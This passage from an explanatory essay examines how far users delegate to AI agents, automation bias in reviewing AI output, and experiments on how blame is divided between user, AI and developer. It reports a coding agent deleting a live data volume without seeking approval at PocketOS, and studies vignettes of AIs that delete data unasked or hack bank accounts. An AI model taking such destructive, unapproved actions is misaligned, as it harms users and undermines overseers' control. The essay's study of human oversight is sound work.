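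Sharma and colleagues deliberately left out technical decisions. If someone at PocketOS had asked Claude how to fix a login problem and followed its advice without reading it, they would not have counted the conversation as this kind of delegation.

### Coding agents that run without approval

For technical work, a coding agent's approval settings show more directly what users delegate. The best figures are in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, so someone has to choose to let it run without approvals. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

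Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work, from a user's instruction until the agent stops. Anthropic takes the higher rate as a sign of "active monitoring", in which experienced users no longer approve each step but intervene when something goes wrong.

That is plausible, but one would expect the same numbers even if users were no more vigilant. A user who approves every action can refuse a bad one, so has little need to interrupt. Once approvals are off, interrupting is the only way to stop the agent. Both figures are also averages across users with similar experience, so the people who switch approvals off may not be the ones who interrupt. Nor are all interruptions about safety, since in about 17% of them Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. And a user who is ready to interrupt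 still has to notice the problem in time.

Users also rely on the agent to stop and ask when it should. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Of the stops it made itself, 12% were to request missing credentials or access, which is what Cursor should have done at PocketOS. Someone who runs an agent without approvals has therefore also left it much of the decision about which steps need a human.

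How much people delegate also depends on the product they use. In Anthropic's 2026 comparison of its own products, the typical blog post written in its chat and office products took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical one written in Claude Code took a single human prompt. Some of this difference reflects who uses each product, but Claude Code sessions involved more delegation even when the same model did the work. A person might well describe either process as using AI to help write a blog post.

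### "Tool" as a statement about who answers for the work

Some people who call AI a tool do not mean to describe how much it does. In *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Flechais (2026) report on interviews that they and a fourth Oxford colleague conducted with 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies. The interviewers asked about times when teams had used, limited or rejected a language model. The distinction between "tool" and "teammate" came from the answers, since the interviewers did not introduce either word.

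When participants called a model a tool, they meant that a person made the decision and would have to defend it. One software engineer was comfortable with a model that made suggestions, explaining, "I'm accountable, so I need to be able to stand behind the decision." A user researcher said that once a model feels like a collaborator, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore." Participants still liked working with a model as a teammate for brainstorming, as long as a person clearly owned the final reasoning.

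Some teams that called a model a tool also made it more of one by narrowing its task or adding steps to review its output. When they couldn't make the roles clear enough, they often dropped the idea, even though they expected it to improve performance.

But saying who is accountable doesn't establish that anyone checks the model's work. An engineer who approves every change without reading it may well take the blame for a bad one, even though the model made most of the decisions. Vishwarupe and colleagues interviewed people about their work but did not observe it, so they could not tell how often this happens.

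### Three readings of the gap

People who describe themselves as more in charge than they are may be wrong about their habits. Or they may know their habits but use words like "tool" to claim authority over the result. They may also want control but knowingly give it up.

The study by Cheng and colleagues is the best evidence that people are mistaken. Most participants wrongly answered a factual question about their own behaviour, and two-thirds were surprised by the correct answer. Their mistakes are hard to explain as a claim to authority, because nobody had asked them who was in charge.

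By contrast, Claude users surveyed by Anthropic did not play down what AI can do. The company asked about 9,700 users how much of their work AI could already do entirely on its own, and linked the answers to samples of their sessions. The users gave higher figures than Anthropic's logs would suggest for people in their occupations, and those whose own sessions were more automated gave higher figures still. But the question was about AI's abilities, and a person can rate those accurately while misjudging how often they defer to it.

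The Oxford interviews support the authority reading most directly, but it also fits some of the creative professionals Anthropic interviewed. All 125 creatives mentioned wanting to stay in control of their work, yet many acknowledged moments when AI had driven the creative decisions. One artist put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas". The artist doesn't seem mistaken about how much the AI contributes, and could still reasonably say they are in charge if they decide which pictures to keep and put their own name on them.

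The authority reading is too flexible, because it fits almost any behaviour. People can claim to be in charge whether they have read every line or none. The Oxford participants may also be unusual, because staff at large companies with formal review processes have good reasons to talk about accountability.

Real inconsistency is harder to establish, but there are signs of it. A musician told Anthropic, "I hate to admit it, but the plugin has most of the control", and seems both aware of handing over control and unhappy about it. One of Cheng and colleagues' participants asked AI to make decisions when under stress but preferred to work things out alone once life went back to normal. A person like that could sincerely describe AI as a sounding board one month and let it make decisions the next.

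For *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 heavy users of ChatGPT and the companion chatbot Replika, and interviewed 30. They found people who had formed deep attachments to a chatbot while denying that it had "real" human qualities such as sentience. The two can be consistent, since people get attached to all sorts of things they know have no feelings. But the finding suggests that a user's stated view of what an AI is can be a poor guide to how they treat it.

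The clearest cases of people disowning what they had delegated come from Sharma and colleagues. In about 50 instances, users sent partners, exes or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many then regretted it. Some told Claude "it wasn't me" or "you made me do stupid things". They had asked for the words and chosen to send them, but afterwards they spoke as though somebody else had acted. Signs of regretted or misaligned action appeared in only 0.018% of conversations. There is no record of whether these users had called Claude a tool, so the cases are evidence of inconsistency about who acted, but only indirect evidence about the word "tool".

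On balance, the idea that people misjudge their own AI use has the best support where they ask for personal advice, the only setting where researchers have compared individuals' accounts with their own logs. It is less convincing for coding agents like Claude Code. Users can gradually start asking a chatbot what to do without noticing, but a coding agent stops asking for approval only after someone changes a setting. At least one person therefore knew about the change when it was made, though they may forget it months later and a colleague may never have known.

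Users who call a coding agent a tool seem more likely to be claiming authority over it than to be mistaken about how much they rely on it, though nobody has tested this properly. Anthropic could, because it already links survey answers to session records. It could ask Claude Code users whether they regard it as a tool, who decides what it does, and how often they let it run without approvals, then check the last answer against the records. Users whose answer was badly wrong would be mistaken about their own habits. Those who answered accurately and still said that they made the decisions would be claiming authority, and Anthropic could then ask what they had done to keep it.

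## Automation bias and the limits of human checking

Reviewing an AI's output improves safety only if the reviewer catches mistakes. Since the 1990s, psychologists have tested how well people do this, first with flight simulators and more recently with chatbots. Participants have usually missed many errors that they had the means to catch.

### Two kinds of error

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated system's output in place of one's own checking and judgment. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka did much of the early research. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the formal definition from their work, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This leads to two kinds of error:

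- A *commission error* is acting on a wrong output, either without checking it against other available information or despite information that contradicts it.
- An *omission error* is missing a problem because the system did not flag it.

Suppose a coding agent asks an engineer to approve a command that would delete live data. Approving it even though the live database's name is on the screen is a commission error. Suppose instead that the agent reviews some code for security holes and reports none. If the engineer therefore doesn't look and misses an obvious hole, that is an omission error. Omission errors are harder to spot afterwards because there is no bad recommendation to point to.

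The research began in aviation, where computers were taking over much of the navigation and monitoring. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students "flew" a simple simulator, following a moving target while also watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that prompted them when to press a button. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed only 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. The students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, although they knew that the other instruments, unlike the aid, were always right.

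The students with the aid underestimated its accuracy. On average they guessed that its instructions were correct about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They also did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the students without it. Taking the aid away would have prevented the errors it caused but led to a larger number of other errors.

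In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 120 medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system that sometimes gave wrong warnings. They accepted 52% to 66% of the false alerts, depending on how complex the task was. They also missed more genuine prescribing errors when the system was wrong than when they had no system at all.

### Complacency, justified trust and offloading

**Complacency** is a failure of monitoring. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, most definitions involve a person who watches an automated system less often than they should, with bad results. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found that it occurs when other tasks compete for the person's attention. Complacency can cause omission errors, so it overlaps with automation bias. But a pilot who reads the gauge, sees that it contradicts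 the computer and follows the computer anyway shows automation bias despite having monitored the system.

**Justified trust** means relying on a system because good evidence shows it is usually right. Someone who relies on a system that is right 99% of the time will occasionally accept a wrong answer. That isn't necessarily bias, particularly if the person had no better information and no practical way to get any. Accepting a single wrong answer is therefore weak evidence of over-reliance.

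**Offloading** means giving a tool a limited part of a task while continuing to think about the task. An accountant who uses a calculator for a long sum still knows what the total is for, and would probably notice if it had three digits too many. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, contrast offloading with "cognitive surrender", in which a person adopts an AI's answer as their own with little scrutiny. They consider surrender broader than automation bias because the person stops deliberating altogether. In an experiment, though, it is hard to tell someone who didn't think about the answer from someone who did and found it convincing.

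### Shaw and Nave's experiments

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, who answered 9,593 questions in total. The questions came from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

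Participants with access to AI could open a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, beside each question. Instructions hidden from them made it give the right answer on a random selection of questions and the tempting wrong answer, with a confident explanation, on the others. Participants could ask it anything or ignore it, and they typed in their own final answers.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the first and third experiments. The chatbot columns include the roughly half of questions on which participants never opened the chat.

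| Experiment | Without AI | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong | Overall with chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | about 51% |
| Third, no incentives | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 49.6% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 63.3% |

Shaw and Nave report that, in their first experiment, accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points when the chatbot was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong (the fall is closer to 14 when calculated from the averages). This is strong evidence that the chatbot's answers changed what people wrote.

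News stories and summaries give two figures for how often people accepted the wrong answers, 79.8% and 73.2%. Both are correct, but the first covers only the first experiment, while the second pools all three, including participants who had a time limit or earned money for being right. Both count only the questions on which people opened the chat. In the first experiment, people opened it for 52.8% of the questions it got wrong, so they accepted its wrong answer on about 42% of all such questions.

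Even the lower of the two published figures exaggerates the chatbot's influence, because some participants who gave its wrong answers would have given them anyway. Those were the answers people tend to reach by themselves, and participants without AI got more than half the questions wrong. The drop in correct answers, from 45.8% without AI to 31.5% with the chatbot, is a better measure of the harm.

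The last column of the table is surprising because people with access to the chatbot did slightly better in the first experiment than people without it, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. If people had behaved the same way at every level of accuracy, the chatbot would have had to be wrong about 64% of the time before access to it did harm. Shaw and Nave themselves call cognitive surrender "not inherently irrational".

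The participants' confidence is more worrying. In the first experiment, those with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without it, and their confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot gave more wrong answers. In the third experiment, participants rated their confidence in each answer separately, and were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. A feeling of doubt would therefore give people very little help in deciding which answers to check.

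In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after each question whether they had got it right. When these participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the control group. They also followed its correct answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Because the same participants received both the payment and the feedback, it is impossible to tell which caused the improvement.

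### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

A person who is unsure can also decline to answer. Shaw and Nave did not measure this, but Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) did, in five experiments with 3,132 people reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*. They asked questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated one, and chose an AI model that answered nearly all the questions wrong.

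In one experiment, people without AI withheld an answer 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could consult it. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, access to AI cut the share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. In the one experiment that measured confidence, access to AI raised it from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale. Besides guessing where they would otherwise have left a blank, some people with AI must have given up answers they would have got right alone.

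The drop in accuracy is weak evidence about AI in general, because the experimenters had picked questions that the model would fail. Some stronger models often answered most of them correctly. The participants had no way of knowing the advice would be so bad, and trusting it a little was reasonable. They also almost entirely stopped declining to answer, which is harder to defend because declining carried no penalty. The same thing happened when the advice appeared on the screen without anyone asking for it, as it does above many search results.

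### Doctors with faulty advice

A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, is a better guide to professional work than film trivia, because professionals have training and reputations to protect. In the summer of 2025, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose to look at ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

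The researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations that half the doctors received. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

Every doctor in the trial had AI advice, so the gap partly reflects the help that doctors with faulty advice missed on three cases. The errors may also have misled them. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline. Wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below that baseline, so at least some of the harm comes from doctors abandoning good judgments of their own.

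Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

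Doctors can gain from AI and over-rely on it at the same time. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model contradicted a physician's correct answer with a wrong one, the physician kept the correct answer about 65% of the time. Physicians resisted 92% of wrong advice that came without a citation, but only 35% of wrong advice that came with one. They seem to have treated a citation as a sign that somebody had already checked the advice, although it should have made the advice easier to check themselves.

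*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* offers some evidence on the other side. In a trial in real clinics, a classifier could not tell notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not. The paper takes this as evidence that doctors were not just copying the chatbot. That is mildly reassuring, but nobody had planted errors for the doctors to catch. The notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway.

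### When a check is worth its cost

Checking takes time, and a business that checked everything an AI produced might as well not have bought it. A check pays for itself if

(AI error rate) × (chance that the check finds the error) × (loss from the error) > (cost of the check).

Suppose a company uses AI to fill in customs forms. A form with an error costs $5,000 in fines and delays, an employee who checks the form has a 50% chance of catching the error, and each check costs $30 of the employee's time. If the AI gets 2% of forms wrong, a check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × $5,000 = $50, which is more than it costs. If the AI gets 0.5% wrong, a check saves only $12.50, which is less than it costs. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 1.2%.

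A company that stops checking because its AI has improved may even end up with fewer bad forms. Out of 10,000 forms, the worse AI gets 200 wrong and the employee catches 100, which leaves 100 bad forms. The better AI gets 50 wrong and nobody catches any, so half as many bad forms remain and the company saves $300,000 on checks. It would be odd to call this automation bias, although an importer whose goods are stuck at the border because of one of those 50 forms may disagree.

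The value of a check depends as much on the chance of finding an error as on the error rate. If the employee can't see the original invoices and only reads the form for oddities, that chance might be 20%, and a check would be worth only $20 even with the worse AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more to an AI as its output gets harder to verify. Some of that deference may be a sensible response to checks that cost more and find fewer errors.

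The size of the loss can outweigh both. If a command could destroy records worth $500,000, a check with a 50% chance of catching the error would be worth $1,250 even at an error rate of 0.5%. It would have made sense for someone at PocketOS to let Cursor edit test files unread but to read any command to delete a live volume before it ran, however reliable Cursor had been until then. People who check every kind of output at the same rate will check too many harmless steps and too few dangerous ones.

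The formula leaves out the harm checks can do. Participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment who consulted the chatbot rejected 7.3% of its correct answers. Suppose the employee wrongly rejects 1% of good customs forms and each rejection costs $1,000. At the 2% error rate, these rejections cost about $10 per form and reduce the value of a check from $50 to about $40.

The user also has to know the error rate, which is difficult for someone who never checks. Occasional checks not only catch errors but also show whether the AI is still as accurate as the user thinks. New software or an unfamiliar kind of form can raise the error rate from 0.5% to 5% without any obvious sign, and people who had good reasons to stop checking will notice later than those who still check.

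### When someone else bears the loss

So far the company has paid for both the checks and the mistakes. Now suppose it bears only 10% of the loss from a bad form, or $500, and its customers bear the rest. At the 2% error rate, a check still saves $50 in total, but only $5 of that goes to the company, which pays the full $30 for the check. If the company cares only about its own costs, it will skip the check, even though checking would leave the company and its customers $20 better off overall. The company would have to bear at least 60% of the loss for checking to make financial sense for it.

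The same thing can happen inside a company. If a manager expects 40 forms an hour, an employee who checks each one carefully will miss the target, while the company pays for the mistakes. The manager's target may therefore make approving forms unread the employee's best option. An employee may also check more than is worthwhile for the company. If one missed error would cost the employee a $20,000 job, a check is worth $50 to them even at the 0.5% error rate, and they will spend $30 of the company's time to save it $12.50.

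People respond to having a personal stake, but only modestly. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid participants ten cents for each right answer and took away ten cents for each wrong one, participants asked for AI advice less often and got more answers right. In the experiment where the advice appeared automatically, correct answers rose from 7% to 14%, about half the 27% that people achieved without AI. Ten cents is a small stake, and nobody knows how much better people would do with their job or a patient's life at risk.

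### What helps

Some of the best evidence is for combining feedback with payment, which doubled the rate at which Shaw and Nave's participants rejected wrong answers. Experimenters who know the answers can easily give feedback, but a company filling in customs forms might not hear about a mistake for months, and a doctor may never hear about a patient who went elsewhere.

Training works best if people see the system fail. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI in hiring, cites earlier research in which people who saw a system make errors during training checked it more afterwards. In an aviation experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This is plausible, because a warning to distrust the system's instructions doesn't help when it gives none. Adding a second crew member made no difference to either kind of error. The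 Pakistani doctors had all taken a general course on AI, but faulty advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped them somewhat.

Warnings can also help if they contain new information. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and six cases, three of which came with faulty advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The traffic light showed them which advice to check more closely, but it would fail when all the models made the same mistake,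 and a physician who trusted it completely would be over-relying on the traffic light instead of on ChatGPT.

This is a selective kind of friction. It offers little support for the more common kind, an "Are you sure?" box before every action, which doesn't help the user identify the dangerous ones. Explanations also have a mixed record. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on medical second opinions, cites a randomised study in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

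### What a human reviewer adds

Human review does not keep an AI a tool if the reviewer always follows it, as the collapse argument showed. Participants in Shaw and Nave's three experiments did not always follow the chatbot, but they missed most of its errors. Across all three experiments, those who consulted it when it was wrong ended up with the right answer 19.7% of the time. This fell to 6.2% with a 30-second limit and rose to 37.1% with payment and feedback.

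These rates affect whether a review is worth paying for. With customs forms and a 2% error rate, a $30 review saves about $20 if it catches 19.7% of errors and about $37 if it catches 37.1%. Only the second saves more than it costs, though the job title and procedure are the same in both cases. Real reviewers may well do worse than these participants, whose chatbot was wrong half the time. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which complacency was more likely with highly reliable systems, which are the systems businesses most want to use.

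A human reviewer may not improve on the AI even when the two together beat a human alone. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians working with AI diagnosed better than clinicians with conventional resources, but did not reliably beat the AI alone. A doctor can still add things that a test on prepared cases measures poorly, such as noticing that the patient doesn't match the notes.

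Reviewers also need to do more than accept responsibility. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of self-driving cars in which people who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware enough to retake control. Overall, participants said they accepted responsibility, but their sense of agency had no significant effect on whether they intended to take over when something went wrong.

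A law can require human oversight, but it can't ensure that the reviewer catches many errors. A deployer can measure how many they catch as the researchers did, by inserting known errors into the reviewer's work and counting how many the reviewer finds. If the reviewer finds eight out of 40, the deployer can expect to miss about four in five errors of that kind. It can then give the reviewer more time or better information, or keep the review as it is, knowing how many errors it is likely to miss.

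## How onlookers divide blame between user, AI and company

When someone relies on an AI and another person gets hurt, onlookers such as colleagues, customers, news readers or jurors decide who was to blame. Psychologists study these judgments with vignettes, short invented stories that differ in one or two details. Participants often blame the AI itself, even when they regard it as a tool. How much blame this leaves for the user and the company depends heavily on the story and on how the experimenters ask.

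### Blaming something that people call a tool

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people to judge a driver who reaches a junction in poor visibility while another car approaches with right of way. The driver's car has an AI assistant that can give warnings by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Versions of the story differed in whether the assistant was active and whether the driver crashed or avoided the other car. Each participant read one version and rated the driver and the assistant from -100 to 100.

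In the versions with a crash, participants on average rated the assistant 47 points more responsible when it was active than when it was inactive, and the driver 28 points less responsible. Yet they called the assistant a tool whether it was active or not. The vibrating wheel produced much the same ratings as the humanlike voice, so the voice doesn't explain the result. Participants still rated the driver 68 points more responsible for the crash than the active assistant.

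In a control study, another 194 people read about a crash in a car with a warning device that did not use AI. When the device was active, they rated it 14 points less responsible and the driver 17 points less responsible, though neither change was significant in the statistical model. This is good evidence that people hold an AI more responsible than an ordinary device doing the same job. The evidence that they hold the driver less responsible because of the AI is weaker. The driver's rating fell by 28 points with the AI, which is not so different from 17, and Longin and colleagues recruited the two groups separately.

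Participants' ratings of how much blame the assistant deserved followed the same pattern as their ratings of how responsible it was. This suggests that they didn't take "responsible" to mean only "helped to cause", a meaning that might be consistent with calling the assistant a tool.

Participants may instead have been blaming the manufacturer. The questions covered only the driver and the assistant, so anyone who thought the company had built a poor warning system could express this only by blaming the assistant. But the questions also left out the ordinary device's manufacturer, and participants didn't blame that device in the manufacturer's place.

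### More credit than blame

When the driver avoided the crash, participants rated the active assistant 137 points more responsible than an inactive one, and about as responsible as the driver. The active assistant's rating was 86 points higher when the driver avoided the crash than when the driver crashed, while the driver's rating hardly changed.

Longin and colleagues offer several explanations. Earlier research found that people give human advisers more credit for good outcomes than blame for bad ones, and they may treat an AI the same way. People may also look for a bad intention before blaming someone, but not need a good intention before giving credit.

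A simpler explanation is that the assistant did its job in both cases. If it warned the driver and the driver still hit the other car, it would be odd to blame the assistant much, so the difference would be reasonable and hardly a bias. A better test would also include a crash in which the assistant gave a wrong warning or none.

People may not treat other AI systems this way, since the evidence comes from one story about a junction. If they do, the companies that sell those systems could benefit. For example, a coding agent that fixed a hundred bugs would get much of the credit, while its user would take most of the blame for a bug it made worse.

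### Whether the AI chose the means

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied an AI that acts for itself, unlike an assistant that only warns a driver. In their story, a user called Henry Brown wants money for a political campaign, and an AI hacks into hundreds of bank accounts. About 160 people each read one of three versions and scored Brown and the AI separately from 0 to 100, so the two scores did not have to add up to 100.

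| Version of the story | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chooses the goal and the means | 87 | 47 |
| The user chooses the goal and the AI chooses the means | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses the goal and the means | 49 | 73 |

Participants shifted most of the blame from the user to the AI once the AI chose the means. Whether the AI also chose the goal made almost no difference. The shift therefore came roughly at the point where a tool becomes an AI agent, though nobody had given participants that definition.

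But the two versions of the story differ in how they describe Brown as well as the AI. In the first version he is a "malicious user" who orders the AI to break into accounts at a particular bank. In the second he asks it to "generate money quickly", which is vague but not criminal. Some of the 37-point fall in his blame must reflect his innocence, but it is impossible to say how much. The rise in the AI's blame from 47 to 74 is easier to interpret, because the AI carried out the same hack in both versions.

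Many real users bear some blame but are not criminals. An engineer might tell a coding agent to delete a storage volume, wrongly believing that it holds only test data. The engineer ordered the deletion but intended no harm, and none of the three versions closely resembles this case.

Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, with the AI giving the instruction and Brown doing the hacking. When the AI told him only to make money quickly and he chose to rob a bank, he scored 94, compared with 74 for the AI that made the same choice. For giving the vague instruction, Brown scored 50 and the AI scored 26. People blame an AI a good deal, but they blame a human more for doing the same thing.

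### Adding a developer

Another experiment added the developer, the company that had built the AI. In the version where the AI chose the means, the developer had failed to run security tests that might have revealed the problem. Participants gave the developer 82 points of blame, the AI 68 and Brown 36. Brown's score was 13 points lower than in the version without a developer, a difference that was only just statistically significant. The AI's score did not change significantly.

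The fall in Brown's score is surprising because the new story added a detail that, on its own, should have raised it. He left the AI unsupervised while he went grocery shopping, although the developer expected users to watch it continuously.

Carro and Lagnado conclude that adding another human party changes how people judge the user but not how they judge the AI. They may be right, but their evidence on blame is weak. The AI's blame score also fell, by about five points, and the difference between its fall and Brown's was not statistically significant. The developer had also clearly done something wrong. A developer that had tested its product properly would presumably have scored well below 82, and its presence might not have reduced Brown's blame at all.

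A guilty user, however, is blamed no less when the developer is also at fault. When Brown ordered the hack himself, participants gave 78 points of blame to a developer that had known the AI could help attack banks and released it anyway. They gave Brown 88, about the same as when the story had no developer.

In a further experiment, the story described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. Where the AI had chosen the means, Brown's blame was 28, compared with 50 when the story described a single AI. The model scored 70 and the agentic tool 79. This may be the most awkward result for a court, because nobody's conduct had changed. Products like Cursor are built from these two parts, so a user's lawyer may want to describe them in detail, while a developer's lawyer may prefer to call the whole product a tool.

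### When nobody knows who made the mistake

Carro and Lagnado told participants who had chosen what. After a real accident this is often unclear, and people may then rely on assumptions about who was in charge. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, tested this in four studies with 1,801 people. Participants read about a two-member team, either a human and an AI or two humans, that processed bank loans and had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The story didn't say which member was at fault, and participants divided 100 points of responsibility between the two.

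When participants imagined themselves on the team, they took 41 to 48 points of responsibility if their partner was human and 48 to 59 if it was an AI. They took more responsibility with an AI partner even though people usually try to avoid blame and could have used the AI as an excuse. They also gave more responsibility to other people who worked with an AI. Across the four studies, the human's share was 7 to 14 points higher with an AI partner than with a human one.

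The likely reason is that participants thought the AI had less freedom to decide. In the second study, differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. But participants judged the AI's autonomy after dividing the responsibility, so some may have been justifying a choice they had already made. Nyilasy and colleagues had not registered their predictions in advance, and every story was about bank loans.

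This result and the one with the warning assistant, where an active AI lowered the driver's responsibility, can both be true because the two experiments make different comparisons. In the third study, participants took 59 points when they worked with an AI and 48 when they worked with a colleague. If a loan officer working alone would get all 100 points for a bad loan, working with an AI would lower the officer's responsibility by 41 points compared with working alone, but raise it by 11 compared with working with a colleague.

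Participants gave most of the blame to the AI when they read that it chose to rob a bank, but they leaned towards blaming the human when the story didn't say who made the mistake. An employee who can't show which decisions the AI made may therefore take the blame for a system they barely controlled. Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A detailed log of what the AI did would help such an employee more than an argument about whether to call it a tool or an agent.

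### Mock jurors who blame the AI

None of these experiments shows how people divide legal fault when they cannot assign any to the AI. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 people in the United States to act as jurors, each in two of four cases. Each case had a victim, a user and a "deployer", the paper's term for the company that had both developed and deployed the AI.

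In one case, a little like the PocketOS deletion, a restaurant owner shares a server with a neighbour's electronics shop and asks an AI to fix the restaurant's slow website. The AI finds the server full and, without asking, deletes old orders that mostly belong to the shop. The neighbour, who manages the server and has twice ignored advice to back it up, loses $100,000.

Participants first learned a simplified legal test of fault. A party is at fault if it failed to take reasonable care, if the harm would probably not have happened otherwise, and if harm of that kind was foreseeable. They then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI.

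Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. The AI received fault in 37% of judgments about the deleted data and 40% of those about an AI that leaked an author's manuscript. But it received fault in only 10% of judgments about a man who ignored an AI's warning to see a doctor, where medical evidence showed that the AI's diet plan had been safe.

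Participants who blamed the AI did not seem to think of it as a person. Their ratings of how far everyday AI systems can plan or control themselves, or feel pain and pleasure, were almost unrelated to how much fault they assigned to the AI. Several pointed to what the AI had done. One gave it 65% because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and gave the company nothing because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

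That answer illustrates a concern raised by Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) in *Blaming Humans and Machines* that people could avoid answering for what they did if an AI takes the blame they deserve. Another participant instead assigned the AI less fault for the leaked manuscript because "it is up to the deployer to teach it that".

### Two ways to measure where the blame goes

The participants then learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and divided the fault again among the other three parties. Nguyen and colleagues use the term *blame leakage* for fault that moves from the AI to the user or the victim rather than to the deployer. They measure it in two ways.

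*Absolute leakage* assumes that the company ought to take over the AI's whole share. Any overall increase for the other two parties is therefore leakage:

absolute leakage = (change in the victim's share) + (change in the user's share).

*Proportional leakage* assumes that the three parties ought to keep their shares relative to one another. Each party has a benchmark, which is what it would get if it kept its relative share after the AI's removal:

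benchmark = 100 × (original share) / (100 - AI's share).

Proportional leakage is the amount by which the victim and the user together exceed their benchmarks.

Three participants happened to divide the fault for the leaked manuscript the same way at first, assigning 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The benchmarks are therefore about 12% for the victim, 47% for the company and 41% for the user. The table shows how each participant divided the fault once the AI was removed.

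| Participant | Victim | Company | User | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 55% | 35% | none | none |
| B | 12% | 47% | 41% | 8 points | none |
| C | 25% | 30% | 45% | 25 points | about 17 points |

After the AI was removed from the list, Participant A gave its whole share of the blame to the company. Participant B spread that share among the company, the user and the victim in proportion, explaining that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility". Participant C gave the victim and the user the AI's 15 points plus, strangely, ten taken from the company, which C therefore blamed less once its own AI was off the list.

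Participants had given the AI some fault in 97 judgments. Absolute leakage occurred in 71 of these (73%), going to the user alone in 31, the victim alone in 23 and both in 17. Proportional leakage occurred in 26 of 95 (27%). This measure excludes two judgments that gave the AI all the fault, because the other parties then had no relative shares to keep.

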